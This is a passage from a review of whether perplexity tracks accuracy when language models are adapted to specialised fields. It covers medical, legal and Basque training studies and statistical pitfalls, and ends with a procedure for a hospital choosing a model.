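| 20,000 | 29.7% | 33.5% | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 27.8% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that the model learned medical language but not the facts the tests require. That is plausible, but the corpus was only loosely medical. For each of three medical tests, they ranked the same pool of 2 million web passages by similarity to the test's questions and kept the top half. They say the three halves barely overlap, which is impossible for halves of one pool. The corpus covers at least half of the pool, so much of the fall in perplexity may come from ordinary web writing.

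They also conclude that perplexity is unreliable for choosing a checkpoint, because the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity was not the most accurate. The few-shot results are too close together to support this. MedMCQA has 4,183 questions, which gives each score a sampling error of about 0.7 points, and all the MedMCQA scores are within 0.6 points of one another. The 20,000-step checkpoint even has the highest average. The paper also gives two different figures for the final checkpoint's zero-shot accuracy on MedMCQA, 30.0% and 27.9%.

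Finetuning on each test's training questions produced much higher scores on PubMedQA, but the medical text still added little:

| Medical training before finetuning | MMLU, medical subjects | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1% | 55.0% | 32.8% | 25.8% | 36.2% |
| 8,000 steps | 30.5% | 55.7% | 32.8% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| 20,000 steps | 30.4% | 55.5% | 33.6% | 27.3% | 36.7% |
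| 25,000 steps | 29.7% | 57.9% | 33.9% | 26.6% | 37.0% |

MMLU has no training set, so its scores come from the model finetuned on MedMCQA. The average score rose by only 0.8 points in total as perplexity fell, while the standard deviations on single tests ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 points. Scores rose most on PubMedQA, by 2.9 points. PubMedQA supplies a research abstract with each question, so a model can score higher by reading medical prose better, without having memorised more medicine.

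A final round of training, which taught the model to prefer right options over wrong ones, raised average accuracy by another 1.4 points. It also made the average gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong options 5.2 times as large. Most of the increase in the gap therefore came from greater confidence in choices the model already made.

The model's small size probably explains part of the result. A model with 100 million parameters can store few facts, and one that scores near chance may learn something without its score improving. But Rahman and colleagues did not train a larger model on the same text, so they could not separate the effect of size from the effects of a loosely medical corpus and a short training run. The result is weak evidence about models that already answer many medical questions correctly.

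### Larger models in medicine and law

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, tested such models. They continued pretraining four base models on a multilingual medical corpus and measured accuracy before and after. The table gives the original score, with the change in brackets:

| Model | MedQA (English) | MMCU-Medical (Chinese) | CMB (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.4% (+0.1) | 69.2% (−1.7) | 63.7% (−0.9) |
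| Qwen3 4B | 62.8% (+0.1) | 82.4% (−1.1) | 78.9% (−2.0) |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.3% (+0.9) | 86.5% (+1.2) | 81.7% (+3.6) |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.9% (+0.3) | 46.3% (+20.3) | 35.6% (+26.0) |

The two smaller models did not improve overall, even though they scored far above chance, so a floor effect cannot fully explain the flat results. Llama 3 improved greatly on the Chinese exams, where it started low, but hardly at all on the English one. Much of its gain may have come from learning to read Chinese medical text. The main results do not include perplexity, so they show only how training affected accuracy.

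The training method matters as well as model size. Zhang, Fang and colleagues also tried copying the layers least important for general ability and training only the copies. On the same corpus, this raised the smallest model's three scores by 1.8 to 2.8 points, although the copied layers made the model somewhat larger. Its predictions clearly shifted from the original model's on 2.2% of tokens in medical text, compared with 5.6% after ordinary continued pretraining, so changing more predictions evidently does not make a model's answers better. The shifted tokens were largely medical terms such as "diagnosis" and "therapy".

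*The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025) reports a more consistent benefit, but measured as perplexity. The researchers continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Portuguese web text. Some models trained only on legal, medical or accounting pages, and others on the whole unfiltered collection. All had the same computing budget, so the specialised models made seven passes through 8.4 billion tokens while the general ones made one pass through 58 billion.

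The test measured perplexity on the letter of the correct option in Brazilian professional exams, with three worked examples in the prompt. The specialised model had lower perplexity than the general one at every size and in all three fields. In law, the specialised 14-billion-parameter model reached its lowest perplexity with 4.3 times less computation than its general counterpart, compared with 1.6 times less at 1.5 billion parameters. The general models did better on Portuguese exams in other subjects, so the filter had not simply selected better writing.

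The study does not report accuracy, so these results may not mean better exam scores. It also averages the perplexities of individual questions instead of their losses, which gives great weight to confident mistakes. Suppose a model assigns the correct letter a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.01 on another. The perplexities are 1.1 and 100, and their average is about 51. A more cautious model with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 averages 6.3, although both models may answer only the first question correctly. Specialised training could therefore improve the measure partly by making a model less sure of its mistakes. The study also reports each model at the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity on the target exam, which makes all the results look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

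*Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) links lower loss to better scores on educational benchmarks. Extending training from 400 million to 1 billion tokens lowered the final loss from 2.12 to 2.03, and scores continued to improve. But the loss was measured on the training text, and with only two training runs, any other measure that falls with more training would fit the scores equally well.

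### Perplexity can improve before accuracy does

Some of the disagreement may come from researchers testing models at different points in training. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, trained OpenLlama 3B on 50 billion tokens of medical web text and tested it every 5 billion. Perplexity on Wikipedia text about medical terms fell steadily. Average accuracy on four medical tests dropped over the first 5 billion tokens, then rose above its starting point. By the end of training, zero-shot accuracy had risen from 36.2% to 37.4%.

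Guo and colleagues argue that answering a medical question takes both medical knowledge and a general ability to follow the task. They think early training adds knowledge but damages the general ability, which recovers later. Consistent with this, the model's scores on common-sense tests also fell and then rose. The checkpoint with lower perplexity could therefore give worse answers when both checkpoints are from early in training, and better answers when both are from late in training.

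Finetuning may restore the damaged ability. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on selected medical text, its medical perplexity fell substantially but its average accuracy dropped slightly. After finetuning on each test, it averaged 76.7%, compared with 69.8% for a model finetuned without first training on the medical text. Most of the difference came from MedMCQA, where accuracy was 81.4% with the medical text and 60.0% without it. On MedQA, the scores were 61.5% and 61.1%. Excluding MedMCQA, the average gain was 2.1 points. The large gain on MedMCQA may have a cause specific to that test, such as similar questions in the medical text.

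### The Basque experiment

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* shows how a model can become much better at predicting text and lose the ability to use worked examples. The field here was a language, Basque, which made up less than 0.005% of Llama 2's original training data. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers made two copies of Llama 2 7B. They trained one on Basque text alone and the other on a mixture with 20% English.
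2. They measured text perplexity on held-out Basque. It fell from 23.6 to 3.58 without English and to 3.35 with it.
3. They tested both copies on Basque multiple-choice questions, mostly with five worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 27.4% to 28.9% without English and to 34.1% with it.
4. They tested whether each copy could still learn a rule from examples, using short lists of numbers or letters with no Basque in them. For instance, after seeing "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", the model should give the largest number in the next list. The original model scored 44.7%, the copy trained with English 43.4% and the other copy 20.1%.

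The copy trained without English lost its ability to use examples. Its score on the number and letter lists fell nearly to zero in the first few steps and only partly recovered. The two copies' Basque perplexity curves looked much the same throughout.

The researchers repeated the comparison with other models and languages:

| Model and language | Perplexity with English | Perplexity without | Accuracy with English | Accuracy without |
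|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 | 3.58 | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 | 2.79 | 42.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 1.73 | 1.82 | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 1.52 | 1.48 | 49.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2.09 | 2.12 | 34.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 | 3.05 | 30.8% | 26.9% |

All twelve trained copies had lower perplexity and higher accuracy than the models they started from. The copy trained with English was more accurate in all six cases but had the lower perplexity in only three, so choosing the mixture with the lower perplexity would have worked no better than picking at random.

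Two remedies support the explanation that abrupt early changes caused the damage. Llama 2 7B reached 35.1% accuracy on the Basque questions when English was included in only the first tenth of training. It reached 34.9% with no English when the new weights were repeatedly averaged with earlier ones, which slows their change. With LoRA, the model kept its ability to use examples, scoring 39.6% on the number and letter lists, but still scored only 28.0% on the Basque questions, probably because the weights changed too little for it to learn the language well.

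*BLOOM+1* (2022) had already found a similar mismatch in Russian. Continued pretraining of the multilingual BLOOM models gave lower perplexity on Russian web text than training small added modules did. But at the larger model sizes, it gave worse results on tests of resolving ambiguous pronouns and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### What separate scores for right and wrong answers reveal

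The Basque researchers also measured perplexity on the letters of the answer options, averaging right and wrong answers separately. In the copy trained with English, the perplexity of wrong answers rose early on, while that of right answers stayed flat or fell slightly. In the other copy, both rose sharply in the first few steps, and the gap between them remained much smaller. The difference in accuracy between the two copies became prominent only around step 3,000, so the separate averages were a much earlier warning sign.

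Answer perplexity alone would have missed much of the successful copy's improvement, because that came mainly from the wrong answers. The two perplexities together can suggest what has changed:

| Perplexity of right answers | Perplexity of wrong answers | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Falls or stays flat | Rises | The model separates right answers from wrong ones better |
| Falls | Falls by a similar factor | The model has learned the answer format or the kind of answer required |
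| Rises | Rises by a similar factor | The model has become less likely to answer in the expected format |
| Rises | Falls | The model separates right answers from wrong ones less well |

The model's choice depends on the most probable wrong option, so recording that option for each question would be more useful than averaging over all the wrong options. The measurement also requires a set of wrong answers, which exam questions include but ordinary question-answer pairs do not.

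### When training on a field worsens its perplexity

Further training does not always lower perplexity. In *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models, OLMo-1B and LLaMA-7B on single subjects and measured perplexity on held-out text from the same subject. Perplexity fell on collections of scientific papers, in areas such as nuclear physics, but tended to rise on Wikipedia subjects such as agriculture and philosophy. The Wikipedia text was more like the models' original training data, so the models had less to learn from it. The plots show the 20 subjects with the largest changes in each experiment, so the effect on a typical subject is probably smaller.

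In OLMo-1B, most of the rise in perplexity came from a few tokens unrelated to any subject, especially line breaks. Suppose line breaks and technical terms each make up 5% of a text. If loss rises from 0.5 to 3 nats on line breaks, falls from 4 to 3 on technical terms, and stays the same elsewhere, average loss rises by 0.075 nats and perplexity by about 8%, even though the model predicts the field's terms better. A benchmark built from a field's key terms would exclude line breaks.

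Öncel and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell whether training changed how well the models answered questions. On some Wikipedia subjects, loss rose even on text the model had just trained on. This suggests that restarting training disturbed the model, perhaps much as it did early in the medical and Basque experiments.

### How closely do small gains agree?

Most of these studies compare a handful of models. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, trained 96 versions of Llama 3 8B, enough to calculate how closely improvements in perplexity and accuracy agree. The training text was paper abstracts, news, YouTube comments or a mixture. For some versions, they added copies of sentences with a noun, verb or adjective replaced by a related word, such as "trainer" for "coach". They compared each of these models with one trained on the original sentences repeated the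 same number of times.

Text perplexity was measured on held-out text of the same four kinds, and accuracy on seven classification tasks after finetuning. When a language model chose the replacement words to fit the sentence, the correlation between the gain in perplexity and the gain in accuracy was 0.38 (p = 0.033). When the words came from a dictionary, it was 0.30 (p = 0.096), which chance could plausibly explain. Differences in perplexity gain therefore accounted for at most about a seventh of the variation in accuracy gain (the squared correlations are 0.14 and 0.09).

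Noise in the accuracy scores may have weakened the correlation. Replacing verbs in paper abstracts with broader terms gave the largest average gain, 4.5 points, but a 30.9-point gain on the GLUE task alone would account for nearly all of it. The seven tasks were also general, such as detecting spam and recognising emotions. Perplexity on a field's own text might correlate better with accuracy on that field's questions, but this experiment measured neither.

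## How should it be used when labelled questions are scarce?

Perplexity works best for shortening a list of candidate models, with the final choice based on a small labelled test. It can often detect a difference between two models with fewer questions than an accuracy test needs. But adding questions doesn't help if perplexity systematically favours the wrong model.

### What each measure requires

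Of text, pair and answer perplexity, only text perplexity needs no labels. The other two need the correct answer to each question, which is itself a label, but they don't need wrong options or anyone to grade what the model writes.

| Measure | Data to collect | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Text perplexity | Running text from the field | None |
| Pair or answer perplexity | Questions with correct answers | None |
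| Right answer against wrong ones | The same, plus plausible wrong answers | None |
| Loss on a written solution | Questions with worked solutions | None |
| Accuracy on written answers | Questions with correct answers | Every answer from every model |

If the answers are single words, grading takes almost no work and accuracy can be calculated from the same data. Answer perplexity is more useful when an expert would have to grade sentences or paragraphs, or when there are too few questions for accuracy to distinguish the models.

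Every measure in the table except accuracy needs the probability a model gives to each token of a supplied text. Anyone can compute this for a model with downloadable weights. Companies that sell access to closed models may return only the generated text, or probabilities only for the tokens the model generated. Neither is enough to score a reference answer, so those models have to be evaluated directly on the labelled test.

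### A procedure

Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer staff questions about its clinical guidelines. It has six open models to choose from and 550 questions with correct answers, but its specialists have time to mark the models' answers to only 150 of them. It could proceed as follows:

1. Name the decision. Will the model answer as it stands or after finetuning, and how many points of accuracy could the hospital afford to lose by choosing wrongly? For finetuning, compare base versions where they exist, since instruction tuning can distort perplexity.
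2. Gather questions, or text if there are no questions, from after the models' release. For text perplexity, about 3 million characters should be enough.
3. Fix the format. Every model gets the same prompt and the same reference answers, along with any special starting marker it expects.
4. Score the correct answers to 400 questions in bits per byte, and keep the result for each question. If a question takes several steps of reasoning, score a written solution.
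5. Where possible, score plausible wrong answers too, such as another drug of the same class. Record how often the right answer has the lower loss per byte.
6. Drop the models that are clearly behind. Have specialists mark the remaining models' answers to 50 other questions, and choose the model using both kinds of evidence.
7. Test the chosen model on the last 100 questions, which played no part in the choice.

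The last step needs separate questions because luck usually raises the winner's score in a comparison. If three models each have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent, the highest of their scores on a 100-question test will average about 74%. On new questions, the winning model will average 70%.

Mistakes that models actually make are a convenient source of wrong answers, but a model tends to assign high probability to its own mistakes. Taking all the wrong answers from one candidate model therefore puts it at a disadvantage. It is fairer to take them from a model outside the comparison or in equal numbers from all the candidates.

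The format has to stay fixed because changing it can lower perplexity without improving performance. *Sample Design Engineering* (2024) compared ways of laying out prompts and answers for the same task. Answers in JSON, a data format full of brackets and field names, had by far the lowest perplexity. But models using JSON did no better than models writing plain lines when given examples in the prompt, and they did worse after finetuning. JSON's perplexity is probably low because the brackets and field names are easy to predict whatever the answer is.

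*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem with style. On two sets of commonsense questions, highly repetitive answers had lower perplexity than good direct answers from GPT-4o, although the model under test was unlikely to write so repetitively. Adding an example answer to the prompt shifted the probabilities towards answers in its style. The hospital could therefore include one sample question and answer in every prompt to show the expected style. It could also score the questions in a second format and check that the models rank in the same order.

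### How many questions are enough?

Take two of the models and the 400 question-answer pairs. For each pair, subtract one model's answer loss from the other's. Suppose the differences average 0.03 bits per byte, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error, which is the typical error that comes from having this particular sample of questions, is then:

standard error = 0.3 / √400 = 0.015 bits per byte

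The 95% interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.059, so the difference is only just distinguishable from zero.

Subtracting the two models' losses question by question makes the comparison much more precise, because the same questions tend to have high loss under both models. Suppose each model's loss has a standard deviation of 1.0 across 400 questions, and the two losses have a correlation of 0.955. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.3, so their mean has a standard error of 0.015. Someone who recorded only the two averages and treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.071, nearly five times as large.

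Accuracy is noisier because each question contributes only a right or a wrong. For a model that gets 70% of 100 questions right:

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points

The standard error of accuracy on the 50 questions in step 6 is 6.5 points. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the error here too, but often not enough to show which is better. Suppose one model gets 72 of 100 questions right and the other gets 68. On 12 of the questions only the first model is right, and on 8 only the second is. The 4-point gap between them is smaller than its standard error, which is about 4.5 points.

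For Bhagia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, a change of 0.01 bits per byte corresponded to about 0.8 points of MMLU accuracy, so 0.03 bits per byte would correspond to 2.4 points. If two models disagree on a fifth of the questions, it takes about 1,400 marked questions for a 2.4-point gap to be twice its standard error. Perplexity on the 400 pairs could replace those marked questions if the same rate held for the hospital's six models, but it may not if they come from different developers.

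Two common mistakes make perplexity look more precise than it is. One is to treat related questions as independent. If the 400 questions come from 40 case reports, ten from each, and the differences within a report have an average correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises from 0.015 to 0.025, and the 0.03 gap is no longer statistically significant. The other is to ignore the number of comparisons. Six models form 15 pairs, so even if all six were equally good, somewhat less than one pair on average would still show a "significant" difference by chance.

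### A precise measure can still be biased

More questions reduce only one of the three parts of a measured difference:

measured difference = difference in knowledge + difference in style and confidence + sampling error

Suppose model A has learned the guidelines better than model B, which lowers A's bits per byte by 0.02 relative to B's. But A was trained to open its answers with a phrase such as "The recommended dose is", and the hospital's reference answers give only the dose. This mismatch raises A's bits per byte by 0.05, so the measured difference favours B, the worse model, by 0.03. With 400 pairs, this difference is twice the standard error. With 40,000 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.0015, and the difference still favours the wrong model but is now 20 times the standard error.

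Comparing the right dose with wrong ones helps with this bias, because the penalty cancels if A's habit makes both less probable by the same factor. The distortion from confidence that Veličković and colleagues described is a separate bias. Fitting a temperature for each model can reduce it, but differences in training and style may remain.

The 50 marked questions are a check on any remaining bias. They are too few to confirm which of two close models is better, but they can show if the model with the lowest loss scores 20 points below the others.

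### The cost of a wrong choice

A proxy metric that orders most pairs of models correctly can still rank a bad model first. Suppose five models have true accuracies of 72%, 71%, 70%, 69% and 50%. A proxy that ranks the 50% model first and the other four in the right order gets 6 of the 10 pairs right, but its top-ranked model is 22 points less accurate than the best one. A proxy that reverses the top four and puts the 50% model last gets only 4 pairs right, but its top-ranked model is 3 points less accurate than the best one.

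Regret is the accuracy lost by following a proxy instead of making the best choice. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates how much regret is possible at a given level of agreement. In one example, based on the 25 training corpora of Magnusson and colleagues, a ranking that put the worst corpus first and was otherwise perfect would misorder only 24 of the 300 pairs. Its pairwise accuracy would be 92%, but choosing its top corpus would lose 7.6 points of accuracy, the full gap between the best and worst corpora.

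The same arithmetic works for any number of candidates. Putting the worst of K candidates first misorders K − 1 pairs out of K(K − 1)/2, so the pairwise accuracy can still be as high as:

1 − 2/K

That is 60% for 5 candidates, 80% for 10 and 92% for 25, so a given pairwise accuracy is less reassuring when there are more candidates.

These are worst cases, and Viola stresses that they are not probabilities. In the real data, the proxies were the test scores of smaller models, and their pairwise accuracy did not exceed 89% at any of the 13 sizes. The corpus with the best proxy score was within one point of the true best at only 4 of the 13 sizes, so regret of more than one point was common even though the worst case is artificial.

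High correlations can be even less informative, especially when a study pools results from several tests. Viola considers someone who uses a proxy to pick the best candidate separately for each test. A pooled correlation of r between K candidates' proxy scores and real scores can limit the regret only if:

1 − r² < 2.92/K

A correlation of up to about 0.85 for 10 candidates, or about 0.94 for 25, does not rule out the largest possible regret. The scores of Magnusson and colleagues' 530-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.977 with those of the 1-billion-parameter models. Even with the full table of real scores, that correlation could not rule out the largest possible regret, 12.1 points. Part of a pooled correlation can come from some tests being easier than others, which does not help identify the better candidate.

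A predictor that does well across many candidates may not do well on the two that someone is considering. One of Viola's cases is a simulator for comparing robot-control programs. Picking the program with the best simulated score on each task lost 1.7 points when all six programs were available, and 14.2 points when the choice was limited to the least favourable pair for each task.

Viola recommends stating the decision in advance and publishing the full tables of proxy and real scores, so that readers can work out the possible regret for their own choice. Testing a shortlist on labelled questions also helps. In the example with five models, the first proxy ranks the 50% model first and the 72% model second, so a labelled test of those two would almost certainly have shown that the 72% model was better.

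### Predicting a field's key terms

A hospital with no question-answer pairs at all could still do better than plain text perplexity. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* describes a way to turn a collection of papers into a test of how well a model predicts the field's own vocabulary. No person or language model has to write any questions. The steps are:

1. Extract about 300 key phrases from the papers' abstracts, such as "reinforcement learning", after removing common academic words and near-duplicates.
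2. Find sentences in the full papers that are close in meaning to each phrase, using a separate model that measures similarity.
3. List the terms that are frequent in those sentences but do not occur with nearly every phrase. For reinforcement learning, they include "policy", "replay" and "critic". A second version favours rarer terms.
4. Cut each sentence just before one of these terms. One prompt ends "involved the use of an Experience", and the target is "Replay".
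5. Record the rank of the target among all the tokens the model could produce next. If the target has several tokens, supply the correct ones in turn and average their ranks.

Each phrase gets 50 prompts, for up to 15,000 in total. The final score is a trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest fifth of the ranks. For ranks of 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 9, 40 and 5,000, the ordinary mean is 507 and the trimmed mean is 4.5. Trimming stops a few failures from dominating the score, but it also discards the hardest terms, which may be the ones that only an expert model predicts well.

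This method leaves out the connecting words that make up most of a text. It also uses ranks, which don't change when a model becomes more or less confident without reordering its predictions, so it avoids one of perplexity's biases.

To validate the automatic benchmark, the researchers took 281 prompts by hand from a deep learning textbook. Across six base models, scores on the benchmark and the textbook prompts had a correlation of 0.99. A benchmark written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4 had a correlation of 0.91 with the textbook prompts, and the researchers used it as the reference in their other experiments.

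They then compared their method with text perplexity on scientific papers in three settings:

| What varied | Key-term ranks | Text perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Llama 2 7B, trained on fields near to or far from artificial intelligence | Correlation with the reference of 0.97, or 0.89 with rarer terms | Weaker correlation |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on 12 fields in turn, from least to most similar | Followed the reference | No clear correlation |
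| Six base models and their instruction-tuned versions | Strong correlation for both groups | Good for base models, unreliable for instruction-tuned ones |

The choice of tokens may matter more than the use of ranks. In the experiment with 12 fields, the probabilities of the target terms followed much the same pattern as their ranks. Anyone who prefers a loss could therefore try computing it on only the key terms. The perplexities also came from a different collection of papers than the benchmark sentences, which may partly explain their weaker agreement.

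Nobody compared the ranks with accuracy on questions, which is the main gap in the evidence. The researchers rejected multiple-choice tests as a reference because changing the order of the options changed the ranking of the models. That criticism is fair, and it is a reason to shuffle the options in any labelled test, but rejecting these tests left only correlations between one sentence-completion test and another. A model might complete "involved the use of an Experience" correctly without being able to say what experience replay does.

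Six models is also a small number for a correlation, because a single model much weaker than the rest can make the correlation high. The test covers four scientific fields and models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Like top-5 accuracy, the ranks depend on the tokenizer.

The researchers say the method resists contamination because anyone can rebuild the test from new papers. But the sentences in their own test came from RedPajama, a public collection made for training language models. To avoid contamination, a hospital would need to use papers or guidelines newer than the models.

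### Learning which tokens matter

In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) learn a weight for every token from the known test scores of other models, instead of choosing the important tokens by rule. For example, the sentence "Each house has 3 * 2 = 6 windows" has nine tokens. One model has a loss of 3 nats on the "6" and 0.2 nats on each other token. Another has a loss of 0.5 nats on the "6" and 0.6 nats on each other token. The first model has the lower average loss, 0.51 against 0.59, but the second is much better at the arithmetic. A high weight on the "6" would reverse their order.

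The weighted loss is:

C = (1/number of characters) × Σ weight × token loss

An S-shaped curve then converts C into a predicted accuracy:

accuracy = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(−α(C − β)))

Here γ is the accuracy of guessing, β locates the middle of the curve, and α sets its steepness and direction. The method learns the weights and the curve together:

1. Collect each model's token losses on a fixed set of texts. To compare different tokenizers, spread each token's loss evenly over its characters, then add up the characters according to one common tokenizer.
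2. Use a small language model, with one trainable layer added, to assign a weight to every token.
3. With the weights fixed, fit α and β to the models' known accuracies.
4. With α and β fixed, adjust the trainable layer to reduce the remaining error. Repeat from step 2.

Ge and colleagues used 550 texts taken from the benchmarks they wanted to predict. They learned the weights from smaller models and tested the predictions on larger ones, such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, including instruction-tuned versions. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated from the published squared errors:

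| Test | Weighted loss | Average loss on all tokens | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

Weighting greatly reduced the error on every test except HellaSwag, where the plain average did slightly better, perhaps because ordinary words are as informative there as other words.

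Answer perplexity, shown in the last column, gave the worst forecasts on all six tests, whereas in Bhagia and colleagues' series of similar models it was often accurate to within about 2 points. Ge and colleagues think that differences in training data affect the loss on the correct answers, so the same loss corresponds to different accuracies in different model families. Mixing base and instruction-tuned models probably made this worse. However, these are errors in predicted scores, and a measure can get every score wrong and still rank most models correctly.

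The comparison also favours the weighted loss because it has a layer of adjustable weights to fit, while the other two measures each have only a simple curve. The weighted loss was tested on new models, but on benchmarks already used to fit it. This is the main obstacle for a hospital with few labelled questions, because learning the weights requires the accuracy of dozens of models on the test in question, and the hospital does not have those scores.

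The hospital could learn weights from a large public medical benchmark and apply them to its own guidelines, but Ge and colleagues did not test this. They note that the method works better on some texts than on others and recommend using text from varied sources. The method seems better suited to a developer who tests many models on the same benchmarks and wants a quick estimate for the next model. Learning the weights for one benchmark took one to three hours on a single processor.

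### Choosing a prompt by its perplexity

An early use of perplexity without labels was to choose the wording of a prompt for one model, not to choose between models. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022), wording greatly affected how accurately OPT 175B, an open model from Meta, sorted news articles by topic. The model got 40.9% right with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

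"Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation" proposed that a model does better with wording it finds familiar. For each task, the paper starts with a few handwritten prompts and adds about a hundred more by automatic paraphrasing and back-translation. It then averages the perplexity of the prompt and the item to classify, without the answer, over 1,000 items. On the news task, the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.81. On the other six classification tasks, it ranged from −0.42 to +0.23, and it was positive for film reviews and offensive tweets.

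Gonen and colleagues suggested using the three prompts with the lowest perplexity. Compared with the handwritten prompts, these raised average accuracy by 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom, another large open model. Most of the gain came from a second news task, where accuracy rose by about 10 points for both models. Without that task, the average gains were about 0.3 points for OPT and 1.0 for Bloom. On the original news task, Bloom did 12.5 points worse with the low-perplexity prompts.

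*What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar method, Perplection, for classifying Chinese text with BERT and RoBERTa. Choosing the template with the lowest perplexity beat choosing one at random in 15 of 16 comparisons with handwritten templates and 11 of 16 with automatically generated ones. Lu and colleagues also noticed that longer sentences tended to have lower perplexity for reasons unrelated to the model's familiarity with them, so in a pilot study they used only sentences of 14 or 15 words and templates of similar length.

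Later tests were mostly unfavourable:

- Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, wrote 550 prompts that differed in one feature at a time, such as tense or a single synonym. Across five models and six datasets, perplexity did not generally explain accuracy, and prompts with rare synonyms or more complex sentences often did better than simpler ones.
- Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, compared several label-free methods on 13 datasets with 100 prompts each. Choosing by perplexity was not the best method on any dataset, and on average it did no better than the average prompt.
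- Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, gave instruction-tuned models 11 versions of each user request. In Llama 2 models, the correlation between perplexity and the quality of the response was weak or absent for about 45% of requests. Positive and negative correlations were about equally common.
- *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-shot Classification* (2024) varied the names of the answer categories in the prompt and found no significant correlation between perplexity and performance.

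It is unclear why the early results were better. Badly written prompts probably don't explain the difference, because the correlations stayed strong when Gonen and colleagues removed such prompts by hand for two tasks. The models and tasks differed between studies, and correlations varied considerably from task to task even in the original work.

Perplexity on the question is also a weak guide to whether a model will answer it correctly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) tested six Qwen and Llama models on a large set of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. Problems with lower perplexity tended to have higher success rates, but the rank correlations were only between −0.17 and −0.23. Because pair perplexity includes the question's tokens, this is another reason to prefer answer perplexity when correct answers are available.

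For tasks with a fixed set of answers, Yang and colleagues found better label-free ways to choose a prompt. One is to look for a prompt that makes the model confident about each item but leads to different answers for different items:

score = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of each prediction

If one prompt makes a model 95% sure that every film review is positive, the average prediction is as certain as the individual ones, so the score is 0. If another prompt makes it 95% sure that half the reviews are positive and 95% sure that the other half are negative, the average prediction is evenly split and has an uncertainty of 1 bit, while each individual prediction has an uncertainty of 0.29 bits. The score is the difference, 0.71. The best variant of this method chose prompts that performed on average 95% as well as the best available prompt. The method needs no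 correct answers, but a model that confidently swapped the two labels would get the same score. Even a few labelled questions would reveal the swap.
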